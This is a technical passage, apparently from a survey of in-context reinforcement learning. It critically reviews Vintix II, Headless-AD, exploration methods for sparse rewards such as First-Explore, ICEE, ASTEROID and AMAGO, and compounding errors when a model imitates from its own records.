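From a cold start on its training tasks, Vintix improved over successive episodes until it performed nearly as well as the demonstrators. It also came close when the simulated robots had different gravity or viscosity, although it needed more episodes. It did worse on entirely new tasks, for which the paper highlights two successes and two failures. Vintix reached 47% of the demonstrator's score at unlocking a door and 31% at opening a door inward with two robot hands, but it did no better than random play at bin-picking and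 worse than random play with a kettle. Polubarov and colleagues concluded that the model could not yet handle significantly new tasks.

Vintix II, introduced earlier, has 209 training tasks in ten domains, and 46 held-out tasks. Its developers describe the 46 as coming from all ten domains, but in their tables they come from nine. The tenth, the MuJoCo robots, has a separate test with changed gravity and viscosity, where the model matched the demonstrator on ten of the eleven robots and scored 0.8 on the other. These are its cold-start results on the 46:

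| Domain | Held-out tasks | What is new | Mean score | Lowest task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial-Benchmark (simulated plant) | 5 | A setting beyond the trained range | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 4 | Road layouts | 0.98 | 0.9 |
| CityLearn (energy use in homes) | 4 | Later months of the same year | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| SinerGym (heating and cooling) | 11 | Mixed weather, after training on hot and cool | 0.79 | −0.1 |
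| Kinetix (two-dimensional physics puzzles) | 6 | Puzzles | 0.33 | 0.0 |
| Meta-World ML45 | 5 | Manipulation tasks | 0.18 | 0.0 |
| HumEnv (humanoid body) | 3 | Poses and movements | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Bi-DexHands (two robot hands) | 5 | Manipulation tasks | −0.38 | −1.3 |
| ControlGym (control problems) | 3 | Two variants and one new equation | −0.83 | −4.5 |

The table gives plain averages of the published normalised scores. The model does well in the first four rows, where the kind of task is familiar but the conditions have changed, and poorly where the task itself is new. The "46 unseen tasks" include both, and more than half are of the easier, familiar kind.

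Not all of the good scores are evidence of learning. In driving and the MuJoCo robots, among other domains, the model started its training tasks close to the demonstrator's level. A policy that good from the start may handle a new road or slightly weaker gravity without using its record. A tester would need the adaptation gain on the held-out variants to tell whether it does.

The averaging method also matters. Polubarov and colleagues report interquartile means, which discard the highest and lowest quarters of the results. By this measure the prompted model scores 100% on ControlGym, and they describe the cold-started model as roughly equal. Yet the cold-started model scored −4.5 on one of the three tasks, far worse than random play.

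Cold start and prompted start gave similar results in eight of the ten domains. Meta-World ML45 is one of the exceptions, and the scores on its five tasks show why the two kinds of test belong apart:

| ML45 test task | Cold start | Prompted with 2,500 transitions of expert play |
|---|---|---|
| Bin-picking | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Closing a box | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Locking a door | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Unlocking a door | 0.2 | 0.9 |
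| Inserting by hand | 0.1 | 1.0 |

When prompted with 25 expert episodes, the model nearly matches the demonstrator on three of the tasks, so it can make the necessary movements. Without the prompt, it seldom finds out what to do. The same gap appears on the 45 training tasks when the target positions are new. On five of these tasks, the model scored about zero without the prompt but matched the demonstrator with it. These failures come from poor exploration rather than missing skills.

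Bin-picking and closing a box seem to be a different kind of failure, since expert episodes did not help at all. An inability to grasp objects can't be the whole reason, because the prompted model matched the demonstrator on the training task of picking up an object and placing it. The model may be unable to interpret demonstrations too far from anything in training, as the missing-hypothesis argument predicts. Training the same model on bin-picking would show whether it could learn the task at all.

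On new target positions, the cold-started model averaged 85%. REGENT, an agent that retrieves similar situations from demonstrations, scored slightly lower with 100 expert episodes. A paper that reported only the 85% figure, or the prompted scores on ML45, could fairly claim generalisation on Meta-World. But on new tasks, the same model controlling the same robot arm averaged 0.18 from a cold start.

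The largest improvement that Polubarov and colleagues report for Vintix II over the first Vintix is 63 points, on ML45. Both models had demonstrations in their context for this comparison, so it measures how well they follow an expert on a new task. The interquartile mean of Vintix II's five prompted scores is about two thirds, so the first Vintix must have scored close to zero even with demonstrations. The gain shows progress in imitation, but it is not evidence of better trial-and-error learning. The cold-start score on unlocking a door fell from 47% for the first Vintix to about 20% for Vintix II, though the two numbers are not strictly comparable because the first Vintix trained and tested with target positions that changed between episodes.

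We also can't tell what produced the gain, because several things changed at once between the two models. The data grew from 87 tasks and 223 million transitions to 209 tasks and 710 million transitions, and the model grew from 300 million to 928 million parameters. The context window shrank from 8,192 to 4,096 transitions. The training objective changed from AD's to DPT's, with the demonstrator's action used in place of the optimal one.

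The part of the network that outputs actions changed as well. The first Vintix minimised the squared error between its action and the recorded one, which pulls the prediction towards an average. If half the demonstrations pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the average runs straight into it. Vintix II uses flow matching, which starts from a random point $x_0$ and moves it to an action in small steps. For the demonstrator's action $a^\ast$, the network learns the direction of travel by minimising

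$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v(h,x_t,t)-(a^\ast-x_0)\big\|^2,\qquad x_t=(1-t)\,x_0+t\,a^\ast ,$$

where $h$ summarises the context and $t$ runs from 0 to 1. Different starting points can lead to different actions, so the model can pass on either side.

Polubarov and colleagues credit the combination of DPT and flow matching. They may be right, but their additional analyses vary only the amount of context. Training AD with the new output method and DPT with the old one, both on the new data, would separate the three main changes.

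One of these analyses shows that the model's action distribution narrows as the context grows from zero to 500 transitions, and presents this as a sign of posterior sampling. This narrowing shows that the model is becoming more certain, but not that it is right. A Bayesian learner that never trained on the true task can also become confident in the nearest task from its training.

### New action sets

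Vintix II has a separate input and output network for each format of observations and actions in its training data. One of the held-out tasks for two robot hands is to hand over an object, and no training task shares its format. The model therefore could not run on this task, and Polubarov and colleagues recorded a score of 0.

For discrete actions, Sinii and colleagues found a way around this problem. They first measured how well AD handles changed actions in a dark room where each action is a sequence of three moves. Five possible moves give 125 actions, and they used 50 for training. AD's success rate fell when they shuffled the numbering of these 50 or replaced them with 50 unseen ones. Adding shuffled action sets to the training data did not help. AD can't run with a larger set unless someone replaces its last layer and retrains it.

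Their model, Headless-AD, drops that layer. At every training step, each action gets a new random vector $g(a)$. The input begins with a list of the vectors for all available actions, followed by the usual record with each action written as its vector. The model outputs a vector $\hat a$ of its own, and the chance of choosing an action depends on how well its vector matches:

$$P(a)=\frac{e^{\hat a\cdot g(a)}}{\sum_{b}e^{\hat a\cdot g(b)}}$$

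Since the vectors keep changing, the model cannot memorise what any of them stands for. It has to learn in context, from the record, what each action does, including when the action set is new. The vectors in a set are at right angles to one another so that raising the probability of one action does not raise that of another.

After training on the 50 actions, Headless-AD did about equally well on new goals with those actions shuffled, with 75 unseen actions and with all 125. It beat AD models retrained for the two larger sets. After training on bandits with at most 20 arms, it was tested on bandits with up to 50 arms, where it matched or outperformed an AD model retrained for each size.

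The tests are simple. In the dark room, trying an action once usually reveals where it leads, while an agent with unfamiliar joints would need far more practice. The method also limits the number of actions, because the action vectors must be at right angles to each other and a space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ such vectors. It doesn't change the observations, so a model that had learned to read coordinates would still be unable to use a camera.

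## Handling sparse rewards and stalled exploration

A model that starts with an empty context has no example of success to learn from until it earns a reward. If rewards are rare, the test may end before that happens. The adaptation curve then stays flat even if the model would have made good use of a reward. Vintix II probably failed this way on the Meta-World tasks that it could do with demonstrations but not without them. Fixed-policy collapse also produces a flat curve but needs different remedies.

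### The wait for a first reward

Suppose a corridor has eight junctions with five exits each. At every junction one exit leads onwards and the other four lead to dead ends, where the agent stays until the episode's 20 steps run out. The only reward lies beyond the last junction. An agent that picks exits at random reaches it with probability

$$0.2^8=0.00000256,$$

or about 2.6 in a million per episode. A context window of 4,096 transitions, the size Vintix II has, holds 204 of these episodes. The chance that any of them contains a reward is about $204\times 0.2^8\approx 0.0005$, or 1 in 1,900. The window will almost certainly fill up with failures.

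How much the agent can learn from those failures depends on what it observes. If it can see which junction it is at, every dead end rules out one exit. An agent that crosses off exits makes two wrong choices per junction on average and four at most, so it should fail about 16 times before reaching the reward, in about its 17th episode. If the agent sees nothing until it reaches the reward, a failure rules out only one of $5^8=390{,}625$ routes. Even an agent that never repeats a route then has a 204 in 390,625 chance of finding the reward per window, or about 1 in 1,900, the same as random play. Memory doesn't help in that case, and the agent could do better only if its training tasks made some routes more likely than others to lead to the reward.

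Before blaming the model, a tester should find out whether any learner could have done better. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a general text, recommends two checks before changing the algorithm: whether a random policy ever sees a positive reward, and whether a scripted expert can solve the task. Both versions of the corridor pass the second check because the expert already knows the route. It's therefore worth adding a third reference, the score of an agent that starts without knowing the solution and learns all it can from its failures.

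In the version with visible junctions, a model that has not learned how to respond to a failure keeps acting on its prior, the action probabilities it would have with an empty context. In *RL + Transformer = A General-Purpose Problem Solver*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) saw similar behavior in Frozen Lake, a game in which the agent crosses a small grid without a map and must avoid holes. They fine-tuned a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the DQN objective on shuffled episodes from 250 maps, then tested it on 50 new ones. The model almost always avoided the holes, but in the large majority of its failures it walked the same loop until the step limit and never explored the rest of the map.

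They attribute this to a mismatch between training and testing. The training contexts mixed successful and unsuccessful episodes, while a cold start produces a long run of unsuccessful ones, which the model had rarely seen. Without forced exploration the model settled into poor routes, so during the first 20 episodes of each test they replaced its actions with random ones, gradually reducing the random share from all to none.

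This warm-up weakens their headline result, a 900% improvement over the course of the test. The agent reached the goal about 10% of the time in the early episodes, when most of its moves were random. The success rate of any fixed policy better than random would also have risen as its own moves replaced the random ones. Only the episodes after the twentieth can show learning without this confound. A random warm-up also wouldn't help in the corridor, where 20 random episodes have about a 1 in 20,000 chance of finding the reward.

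Some agents discard failed episodes. *ICR-RL* describes an agent that estimates action values by regression on the episodes in its context, and a new episode enters the context only if its return exceeds the 95th percentile of the returns already there. While every return is zero, no new episode can qualify, so the agent builds no record of where it has already looked. *ICR-RL* reports that the agent tends to do poorly with sparse rewards but does not analyse why. The filter seems a likely contributor, which would be easy to test by also admitting failed episodes that reached new states.

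### How the training methods pass the problem on

AD learns to search by copying a source algorithm, so it searches about as well as that algorithm did. Grigsby and colleagues replicated AD on the key-and-door task using histories from 700 source agents, each trained for 50,000 steps. The resulting model reached a high return, but took roughly as long as the source agents had. Thinning the histories can speed this up, as Laskin and colleagues found, but only by a constant factor. A source agent that searches the corridor at random needs 390,625 episodes on average to find the reward, and keeping every tenth episode still leaves about 39,000.

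The source algorithm may also never find the reward. Dataset builders may then drop the task, as the XLand-100B team did, which leaves the model with only histories in which search found a reward fairly soon. In a hard test, the model is then most likely to face the kind of history its training covered least, such as 200 failures in a row.

DPT imitates an expert that never searches, so its exploration comes entirely from its uncertainty about the task. This works only if the training contexts contain the kinds of evidence the model will meet later. In Lee and colleagues' design, the context can come from random play. In the corridor with visible junctions, random play reaches the eighth junction in 1 episode out of 78,125, so only about 1 full training window in 380 contains any evidence about that junction's exits. The model therefore gets almost no practice at eliminating exits at the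 last junction, though it gets plenty at the first.

According to *Asymmetric On-Policy Distillation Learns In-Context Exploration* (Poddar, Bao and colleagues, 2026), DPT's guarantee holds only if the training data cover every history that could arise, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. The paper also proves that a model trained on fixed contexts, with average error $\epsilon$, can drift from posterior sampling by an amount of order $\epsilon K^2$ over $K$ episodes, because its own behaviour produces histories unlike those in its training data. If the training histories come from the model itself, the gap is of order $\epsilon K$. The gap can therefore grow with the length of the test, but these are bounds and don't predict its size for a particular model.

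Behaviour cloning copies recorded actions from good play, without any cross-episode context. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data* reports that it did poorly in the sparse-reward dark room environment because it explored new tasks badly.

Memory-based meta-reinforcement learning can encourage exploration by giving the agent credit for exploring early, but a low discount factor can remove most of that credit. Suppose episodes last 20 steps and exploration now earns a reward 20 episodes later, after 400 steps. With $\gamma=0.99$, that reward is discounted to $0.99^{400}$, or 1.8%, of its value, so the agent has almost no reason to explore. With $\gamma=0.999$, it keeps 67% of its value. Grigsby and colleagues note that unstable training had kept nearly all earlier methods at 0.99 or below. Their method, AMAGO, generally acts with 0.999 or more.

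### Exploration that costs reward

The other obstacle remains even with a good discount factor. Norman and Clune (2023) argue in *First-Explore, then Exploit* that agents trained on total return can learn to avoid exploring when exploration lowers reward at first. Early in training, the agent can't yet use what it discovers, so exploration only lowers its return and training pushes it towards safe behaviour. It then never gathers the experience that would teach it to use discoveries.

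One of their tasks, Dark Treasure Rooms, makes the trap easy to calculate. The agent moves through a grid it cannot see, and some cells hold a reward drawn uniformly between −4 and 2. An unvisited reward cell is therefore worth −1 on average. One in three is positive, and the positive ones are worth 1 on average. Suppose that in the nine remaining episodes of a ten-episode test, the agent returns to a good cell with probability $q$ and always avoids the bad ones. The average value of trying a cell in the first episode is

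$$-1+\tfrac13\cdot 9q=3q-1.$$

Exploring pays only if $q$ exceeds one third. An untrained agent is below that, so its best move for now is to stand still.

Norman and Clune compared their method with three others that train on total return. RL² is the recurrent agent that Duan and colleagues introduced. VariBAD adds an explicit belief about which task the agent faces, and HyperX adds a training bonus for visiting new states. The other two tasks were a bandit with 100 pulls, in which the first arm always pays 0.5 and the rest average 0, and Ray Maze, whose three visible reward locations each have a 30% chance of paying 1 and otherwise pay −1. These are the mean total rewards:

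| Task | First-Explore | RL² | VariBAD | HyperX | Random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit with one fixed arm | 127.7 | 56.1 | – | – | 5.2 |
| Dark Treasure Rooms | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.2 | −5.5 |
| Ray Maze | 0.47 | 0 | 0 | 0.07 | −0.23 |

In the bandit, four of the five RL² runs learned to pull only the safe arm and collected exactly 50 in reward. Norman and Clune left VariBAD and HyperX out of this comparison because they did badly even on an easier version. In Ray Maze, RL² and VariBAD learned to spin on the spot in all five runs.

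The easier versions provide the most convincing evidence. When the first arm gave a reward of 0 instead of 0.5, RL² explored the other arms and earned a high total. When the treasure rooms had no negative rewards, all three rival methods moved around and collected reasonable totals. The first change only lowered the bandit's rewards, yet RL² did better, so the reward lost by exploring must have caused the failure.

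First-Explore avoids the trap by training two policies that share one transformer and differ only in the last layer. The explore policy plays a series of episodes, which fill the context, and after each one the exploit policy plays an episode using that context. An exploit episode counts as good if its return matches or beats the best so far. An explore episode counts as good if the next exploit episode beats the best so far. Each policy learns to imitate its own good episodes, so the explore policy is not penalized for losing reward. After training, the designers try different numbers of exploring episodes and keep the number that gives the highest total reward. In the treasure rooms, the best choice was to explore twice and then exploit for the other eight episodes. This earned 2.0, against 1.78 for a hand-written policy that explored perfectly once and then exploited perfectly.

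First-Explore does not solve the problem of sparse rewards. Norman and Clune attribute the failures they study to exploration that requires giving up immediate reward, and their method still needs the exploit policy to score now and then during training. In the corridor it almost never would, so no explore episode would count as good and the explore policy would have nothing to imitate. They suggest a curriculum that starts with easier tasks. The fixed switch from exploring to exploiting is also a weakness when rewards are rare, because an agent that stops exploring after two episodes may have found nothing to exploit. *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration* (2025) trains one network to choose what to observe next and another to infer the hidden fact. The first network can also learn an action that ends the search once the evidence is strong enough, which could replace the fixed switch.

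### Learning to search from an expert that already knows

A designer who knows the answer to every training task does not need to wait for a reward during training. *In-Context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Tomasi and Ghiassian, 2024) uses this knowledge to train a model called ICEE. In the dark-room task, the demonstrator is given the goal's location. It moves towards the goal with probability $1-\varepsilon$ and makes some other move with probability $\varepsilon$, drawing a new $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 for every episode. Each training sequence consists of 50 such episodes (20 in the key-and-door task) in no particular order.

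The demonstrator makes rewards common. If it walked the corridor under the same rule, its chance of choosing all eight exits correctly, averaged over $\varepsilon$, would be

$$\int_0^1 (1-\varepsilon)^8\,d\varepsilon=\tfrac19,$$

compared with 2.6 in a million for random play. About nine in ten sequences of 20 episodes would contain at least one reward.

That alone doesn't teach a model to search. Dai and colleagues trained AD on the same sequences, and it did slightly worse than the demonstrator's average. ICEE labels each episode 1 if its return beat those of all earlier episodes in the sequence, and 0 otherwise. The model learns to predict actions given this label, which is always set to 1 at test time. After a string of failures, the training episodes labelled 1 are those that reached the goal, which must lie somewhere the failures had not ruled out. Setting the label to 1 therefore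 makes the model try places it has not yet visited. A second label gives the reward still to come within the episode, with a small penalty for each unrewarded step so that the model favours short routes.

Demonstrators can have bad habits, and imitation would pass these on. Dai and colleagues therefore weight every recorded action by

$$\frac{U(a)}{\pi(a\mid o)},$$

where $U$ gives every action the same probability and $\pi$ is the demonstrator's policy. They tested this with a demonstrator that went left two thirds of the time regardless of the goal. Suppose the goal is straight to the right, $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 and the mistakes spread evenly over the other four moves. The demonstrator then goes right with probability 0.17 and left with probability 0.71, so the weights are 1.2 and 0.28, and each recorded step to the right counts about four times as much as a step to the left. In test rooms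 with the goal on the right, the weighted model clearly beat an unweighted one. In the three environments without this bias, the weighting made little difference.

Across 100 new tasks per environment, ICEE learned within tens of episodes, whereas AD had needed hundreds. Its action probabilities also became steadily more concentrated as the record grew, as expected if its search was narrowing. When Dai and colleagues sorted AD's training episodes from most random to least, much as in AD^ε, AD solved the tasks by the end of the sequence. But sorted AD failed in the room with the left-leaning demonstrator because it copied the demonstrator's habit of going left. ICEE is still far from ideal in the dark room, which can be searched completely in four episodes, and its training needs a demonstrator with access to the answer.

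ASTEROID, the method of Poddar and colleagues from October 2026, also uses a knowing expert but takes the failures from the model itself. Training goes in rounds:

1. The first model learns to imitate the expert with no earlier episodes in its context.
2. In round $k$, the current model plays $k$ episodes of a training task, and these become the context.
3. The expert, which can see the hidden part of the task, plays one episode of the same task.
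4. The model trains to reproduce the expert's episode given the context, and the next round begins.

In a task with three doors, one of which is right, the first model can only pick at random, so it succeeds a third of the time in every episode. When the record shows a failure at door A, the expert went to door B in half of the training tasks with that record and to door C in the other half, so a model trained on such records learns to choose between B and C. After failures at both A and B, the expert always went to C. The model's chance of opening the right door is therefore 1/3 in the first episode, 2/3 in the second and 1 in the third, although the expert never searched for anything.

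In the corridor, this also fixes the shortage of contexts that reach the later junctions. As the model learns to eliminate exits at the first junctions, its episodes get further, so the next round's contexts contain evidence about later ones. Training would need at least 17 rounds, since the search takes 17 episodes on average.

Imitating the expert's whole episode also helps. An older method called DAgger lets the model act and asks the expert for the right action at every step. If the goal may be on either side, the model learns the average of the two answers at each step and goes back and forth. A whole expert episode shows that the expert keeps going left after a first step to the left, so the model can learn to commit to one side. In these experiments, DAgger did worse than plain behaviour cloning.

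Poddar and colleagues tested ASTEROID in 11 environments, mostly with three training runs each. In simulated robot manipulation, it needed about 100 times fewer environment steps than methods that relied on reinforcement learning. When a simulated four-legged robot had to find a hidden goal, ASTEROID often succeeded, while RL² and DPT almost never did. A simulated robot arm that could feel but not see picked up a cube in about 92% of attempts. On a real arm with its cameras off, ASTEROID beat behaviour cloning by 40%, but with only ten trials, the difference is only a few grasps.

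Poddar and colleagues also compared ASTEROID with Claude Opus 5.5, a current frontier language model, on inserting a peg using only a camera on the robot's wrist. Claude wrote short control programs and succeeded about 50% of the time, compared with 78% for ASTEROID. The researchers conclude that frontier models lack the ability to explore through their context, but other results from the same experiment make explanations such as poor control more plausible. With the whole scene visible, Claude succeeded about 65% of the time and ASTEROID's privileged expert about 90%. Hiding the scene therefore lowered Claude's success rate by about 15 points, and ASTEROID scored about 12 points below its expert, so most of the gap between Claude and ASTEROID was present before either had to search.

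ASTEROID's main limit is that it learns from an expert that already knows the goal. Suppose a sign by the entrance of a dark room shows where the goal is. The best strategy is to read the sign first, but the expert never goes near it, so no training episode includes a visit to it. The model will ignore the sign and search the room cell by cell. Poddar and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest training a second policy on top to gather information that the expert never needs.

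Reinforcement learning could in principle discover the sign. In *METTA*, Najar, Hasani and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with PPO on whole multi-episode trials and gave it two kinds of memory, one that updates at every step within an episode and one that stores a summary of each finished episode. The agent outperformed transformer-based agents in PointMaze, where the only reward is at the goal. Najar and colleagues also show its paths on one task in episodes 1, 2, 5 and 10, where it moved into new regions and repeated itself less over time. An agent that uses its failures well should behave this way, though paths on a single task are only an illustration. METTA fits the definition of a frozen model only loosely, because its trained weights stay fixed but its step-by-step memory consists of small weights that change during the test and reset with each episode.

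### Relabelling failed attempts

AMAGO addresses sparse rewards by changing the training data. Each task comes with an instruction, a list of goals that the agent receives as input, and the agent earns a reward of 1 for each goal it completes. Suppose the instruction is to visit A and then B in a maze, and the agent reaches A, wanders past C and never finds B. Grigsby and colleagues store the attempt, replace the instruction with "A, then C", and recompute the rewards. The attempt now counts as a success at the new task, so the agent can learn from it how to reach C.

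In 30-by-30-cell mazes with a limit of 1,000 steps, the full agent did well, but every version without relabelling failed. Removing memory from the full agent roughly halved its success rate. In 15-by-15 mazes, the agent could learn without relabelling, but its results varied a lot between runs. With relabelling, its success rate was nearly perfect. In a small delivery game where the agent has to remember which turns were wrong on earlier tries, no version without relabelling did better than random.

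Relabelling also helped the agent explore in Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft in which making advanced tools requires several earlier steps. The agent trained on lists of up to five goals. Following a list of things it could already do brought it to a point where a few random actions had a fair chance of achieving something new, which then became part of later lists. When Grigsby and colleagues relabelled only one goal at a time, or revealed the instruction step by step, the agent no longer completed the advanced goals.

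Relabelling every stored attempt as a success is a mistake, however, because the value estimate then only has to predict when the agent will reach the goal, not whether it will. With a discount factor near 1, that timing barely affects the value. AMAGO therefore relabels attempts with a mixture of outcomes, from the true result to complete success, and favours rare goals over common ones.

*Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that relabelling cannot provide experience of a late stage of a task if the policy never reaches it. The paper instead starts training episodes part of the way through the task and adjusts the starting point according to how often the agent succeeds, while testing only from the true start. In the corridor, a random choice at the last junction succeeds one time in five. Once the agent has learned that choice, it can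 start one junction earlier, where again one choice in five is right. Learning the whole route this way takes about 40 random attempts on average, compared with 390,625 when starting from the beginning each time. The trainer must be able to place the agent anywhere in the task, which is easy in a simulator and rarely possible elsewhere.

These methods make training possible on tasks with rare rewards, but the model still has to find the reward on its own in a new task. AMAGO's agents knew their goals and had to learn an unfamiliar maze or road. In a dark room the goal is hidden, so relabelling would rewrite the rewards in the stored record, and the agent's later moves in that record would not reflect the new rewards. Reverse curricula can produce a source agent for AD that solves the task, but its history would be full of starts near the goal, which a cold-started model never gets.

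### Telling a stall from a collapse

A learning curve that stays near zero can mean either that the model can't learn from rewards or that its exploration stalled before it found any. A tester should first check which test runs contained a reward, because runs without one can't show whether the model learns from rewards. If the other runs improve soon after their first reward, the model can learn, and the flat runs are probably stalls.

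Published learning curves sometimes hide failed exploration. Some of the curves in *From Memories to Maps* (2025), a study of how transformers learn in grid worlds and tree-shaped mazes, exclude environments where the model never saw a reward. That is reasonable for studying what happens after a reward, but it makes the model look more reliable than it is. If 40 of 100 runs never find the goal and the other 60 reach a perfect score of 1, the filtered curve ends at 1 and the full one at 0.6. The share of runs without any reward should be reported beside the curve.

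When hardly any run contains a reward and the model has stalled, the tester can add one successful episode to its context and let it continue. A model that stalled for lack of rewards then starts to succeed, while one that has collapsed into a fixed policy carries on as before.

As in the earlier test for copying, the added episode should show weak play, but the agent should still reach the goal. In the dark room with the goal three cells to the right and two up, for example, the episode could show the agent wandering, crossing the goal once and moving on, for a return of 1. A model that ignores its context still scores about 0, and a model that copies the episode repeats the detour and scores about 1. A model that learns from the episode walks straight to the goal and stays there, for a return of 16. Blanking the reward in that episode should lower the learning model's score but not the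 copying model's.

Rentschler and Roberts ran a similar test on Frozen Lake. They gave the model two paths that crossed, one ending in a hole and the other at the goal, on a map where it had to follow part of one path and then switch to the other. It succeeded in all five trials. The model had circled the same loop when it had seen only failures, but it could use a success once it had one, and it did more than copy a single path. Five trials on one arrangement are few, and they report no run of the same map without the rewarded path, but the result suggests that the loops were a case of stalled exploration.

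If the model responds to the success it was given, the easiest remedy may be to keep supplying one, since starting with one demonstration in the prompt takes far less work than retraining. Retraining for exploration is worthwhile when no demonstrations will be available in deployment. If the model doesn't respond, the tester should try a full expert demonstration before concluding that the model ignores its context. It may instead be unable to interpret an episode from a task too unlike its training tasks, or unable to carry out the movements, and better exploration would fix neither problem.

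## When the model's own mistakes fill its context

The test for stalled exploration adds a successful episode that the model did not produce. In ordinary use, the model chooses every action in its context, whereas in training a source algorithm or another behaviour policy chose them. An early error in use therefore produces a context slightly unlike any in the training data. This makes a second error more likely, which takes the context further from the training data.

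Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, describe the mismatch as a difference between two losses:

$$L_f(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{H_t\sim f}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell\big(\mathrm{TF}_\theta(H_t),a_t^\ast\big)\Big],\qquad L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{H_t\sim \mathrm{TF}_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell\big(\mathrm{TF}_\theta(H_t),a_t^\ast\big)\Big]$$

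Here $H_t$ is the record at step $t$, $a_t^\ast$ is the optimal action, $\ell$ is the prediction loss and $f$ is the behaviour policy. Training lowers $L_f$, but the model's performance in use depends on $L$. The two differ only in whether $f$ or the model chose the actions in the record. A low loss on held-out data doesn't show that $L$ is low, because $f$ chose the actions in that data too. The trainer can't collect records of the trained model's actions in advance, because they depend on weights that training has not yet produced.

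### The cost of a slip in ordinary imitation

The problem is older than transformers. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that an agent that copies an expert can fall behind it by an amount that grows with the square of the task's length. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives their result for a deterministic expert as

$$J(\pi^\ast)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\min\{H,\ \epsilon H^2\},$$

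where $J$ is the expected return of the expert $\pi^\ast$ or the copy $\hat\pi$, $H$ is the number of steps and $\epsilon$ is the probability that the copy gets the expert's action wrong in a state.

The square comes from the agent's inability to get back on track. The first error falls on step $t$ with probability $\epsilon(1-\epsilon)^{t-1}$, and an agent that is lost from then on forfeits the remaining $H-t+1$ steps. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the expected loss is

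$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}0.01\times 0.99^{\,t-1}\,(101-t)\approx 37.2 .$$

An agent that has a 1% chance of erring at each step and never recovers from a mistake loses, on average, 37 steps' worth of reward on a 100-step task. If it recovered immediately after every mistake, it would lose one. On a 10-step task, the agent that never recovers loses 0.53, so making the task ten times as long increases the loss 70 times. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% reduces the loss on the 100-step task to 4.9.

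The classical remedy is DAgger, introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). According to that paper, methods that train on states the learner itself reaches can keep the expected number of mistakes roughly proportional to the length of the task. But *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that DAgger can't improve on simply copying an expert in the worst case. For example, if an agent walking along a cliff edge falls, an expert's advice can no longer help it.

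### What a record of many episodes changes

An in-context learner starts each episode afresh but keeps earlier episodes in its context, so the harm from a mistake depends on how the model responds to those episodes. Suppose it plays 50 episodes of 20 steps, with a 1% chance of error at each step. If a mistake ruins only the rest of its own episode, the agent loses about 2 steps per episode on average, or about 10% of the 1,000 steps. If the bad episode also misleads the model in every later episode, one mistake ruins all the remaining steps, and the expected loss rises to about 901 steps.

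A good learner should do better than either case, because its errors come with rewards that expose them. A wrong turn in the dark room rules out the cells it crossed. In theory, it should not even matter who made the error. By Bayes' rule, the probability of task $M$ given the record $D$ is

$$P(M\mid D)\;\propto\;\Lambda(M)\prod_t P_M(s_t\mid s_{t-1},a_{t-1})\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Alg}_0(a_t\mid D_{t-1},s_t)\;\cdot\;P_M(r_t\mid s_t,a_t),$$

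where $\Lambda(M)$ is the task's share of training and $\mathrm{Alg}_0$ is the algorithm that wrote the record. The factor for $\mathrm{Alg}_0$ is the same for every task, so it cancels. A random policy's wrong turn and the model's own wrong turn are equally good evidence.

The cancellation fails if the demonstrator who produced the training records knew the task. Suppose a good button pays 60% of the time, a bad one pays 40% of the time, and a demonstrator who knows which is which presses the good one 90% of the time. A model trained on these records learns, correctly, that a press on the left button means 9-to-1 odds that the left button is the good one. If that press doesn't pay, the odds fall to 6 to 1.

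Now suppose the model starts with an empty context, guesses the left button and gets no reward. If it treats its own guesses as a demonstrator's choices, each failed press makes it more confident in the left button, and so more likely to press it again. After three failed presses, its odds are 216 to 1 in favour of the left, when they should be 8 to 27.

Noise distillation also uses a demonstrator that knows the goal, yet Zisman and colleagues' models learned from a cold start. Decisive rewards can therefore evidently outweigh the misreading. The button example is hard because a single failure provides little evidence.

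Real models also react to features of a record that carry no evidence. In bandits with normally distributed rewards, Chen, Du and colleagues replaced each arm's rewards with that arm's average plus noise centred on zero. An ideal learner that knows the noise level would act the same on both versions. DPT's action probabilities shifted, both on records the researchers supplied and on records DPT had collected itself. The researchers then rebuilt the network so that the order of transitions could no longer affect its output, but it remained sensitive to the replaced rewards.

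Each test used 5,000 sampled bandits, enough to detect even a small shift, so the tiny p-values show that the shifts are real but not that they are large. The model can still choose different actions when two records contain the same evidence but have different authors.

### A bound with a term for who wrote the record

Lin, Bai and Mei measured the cost of a mismatch between the algorithm that wrote the training contexts and the one the model learns to imitate. They proved that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

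$$\big|\text{reward}_{\hat\theta}(T)-\text{reward}_{E}(T)\big|\;\le\;c\,\sqrt{\mathcal R}\;T^2\,\big(e_{\text{data}}+e_{\text{model}}\big).$$

The left side is the gap in expected total reward over $T$ steps between the trained model and the imitated algorithm. On the right, $c$ is a constant. The error $e_{\text{data}}$ comes from having only $n$ training records, and its square is $\log(\mathcal N_\Theta T/\delta)/n$, where $\mathcal N_\Theta$ counts the meaningfully different models that the network can represent. The error $e_{\text{model}}$ is the square root of $\varepsilon_{\text{real}}$, which measures how far the best of those models is from the target. The mismatch enters through the distribution ratio

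$$\mathcal R=\mathbb E\left[\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\mathrm{Alg}_E(a_t\mid D_{t-1},s_t)}{\mathrm{Alg}_0(a_t\mid D_{t-1},s_t)}\right],$$

an average over records written by the imitated algorithm $\mathrm{Alg}_E$.

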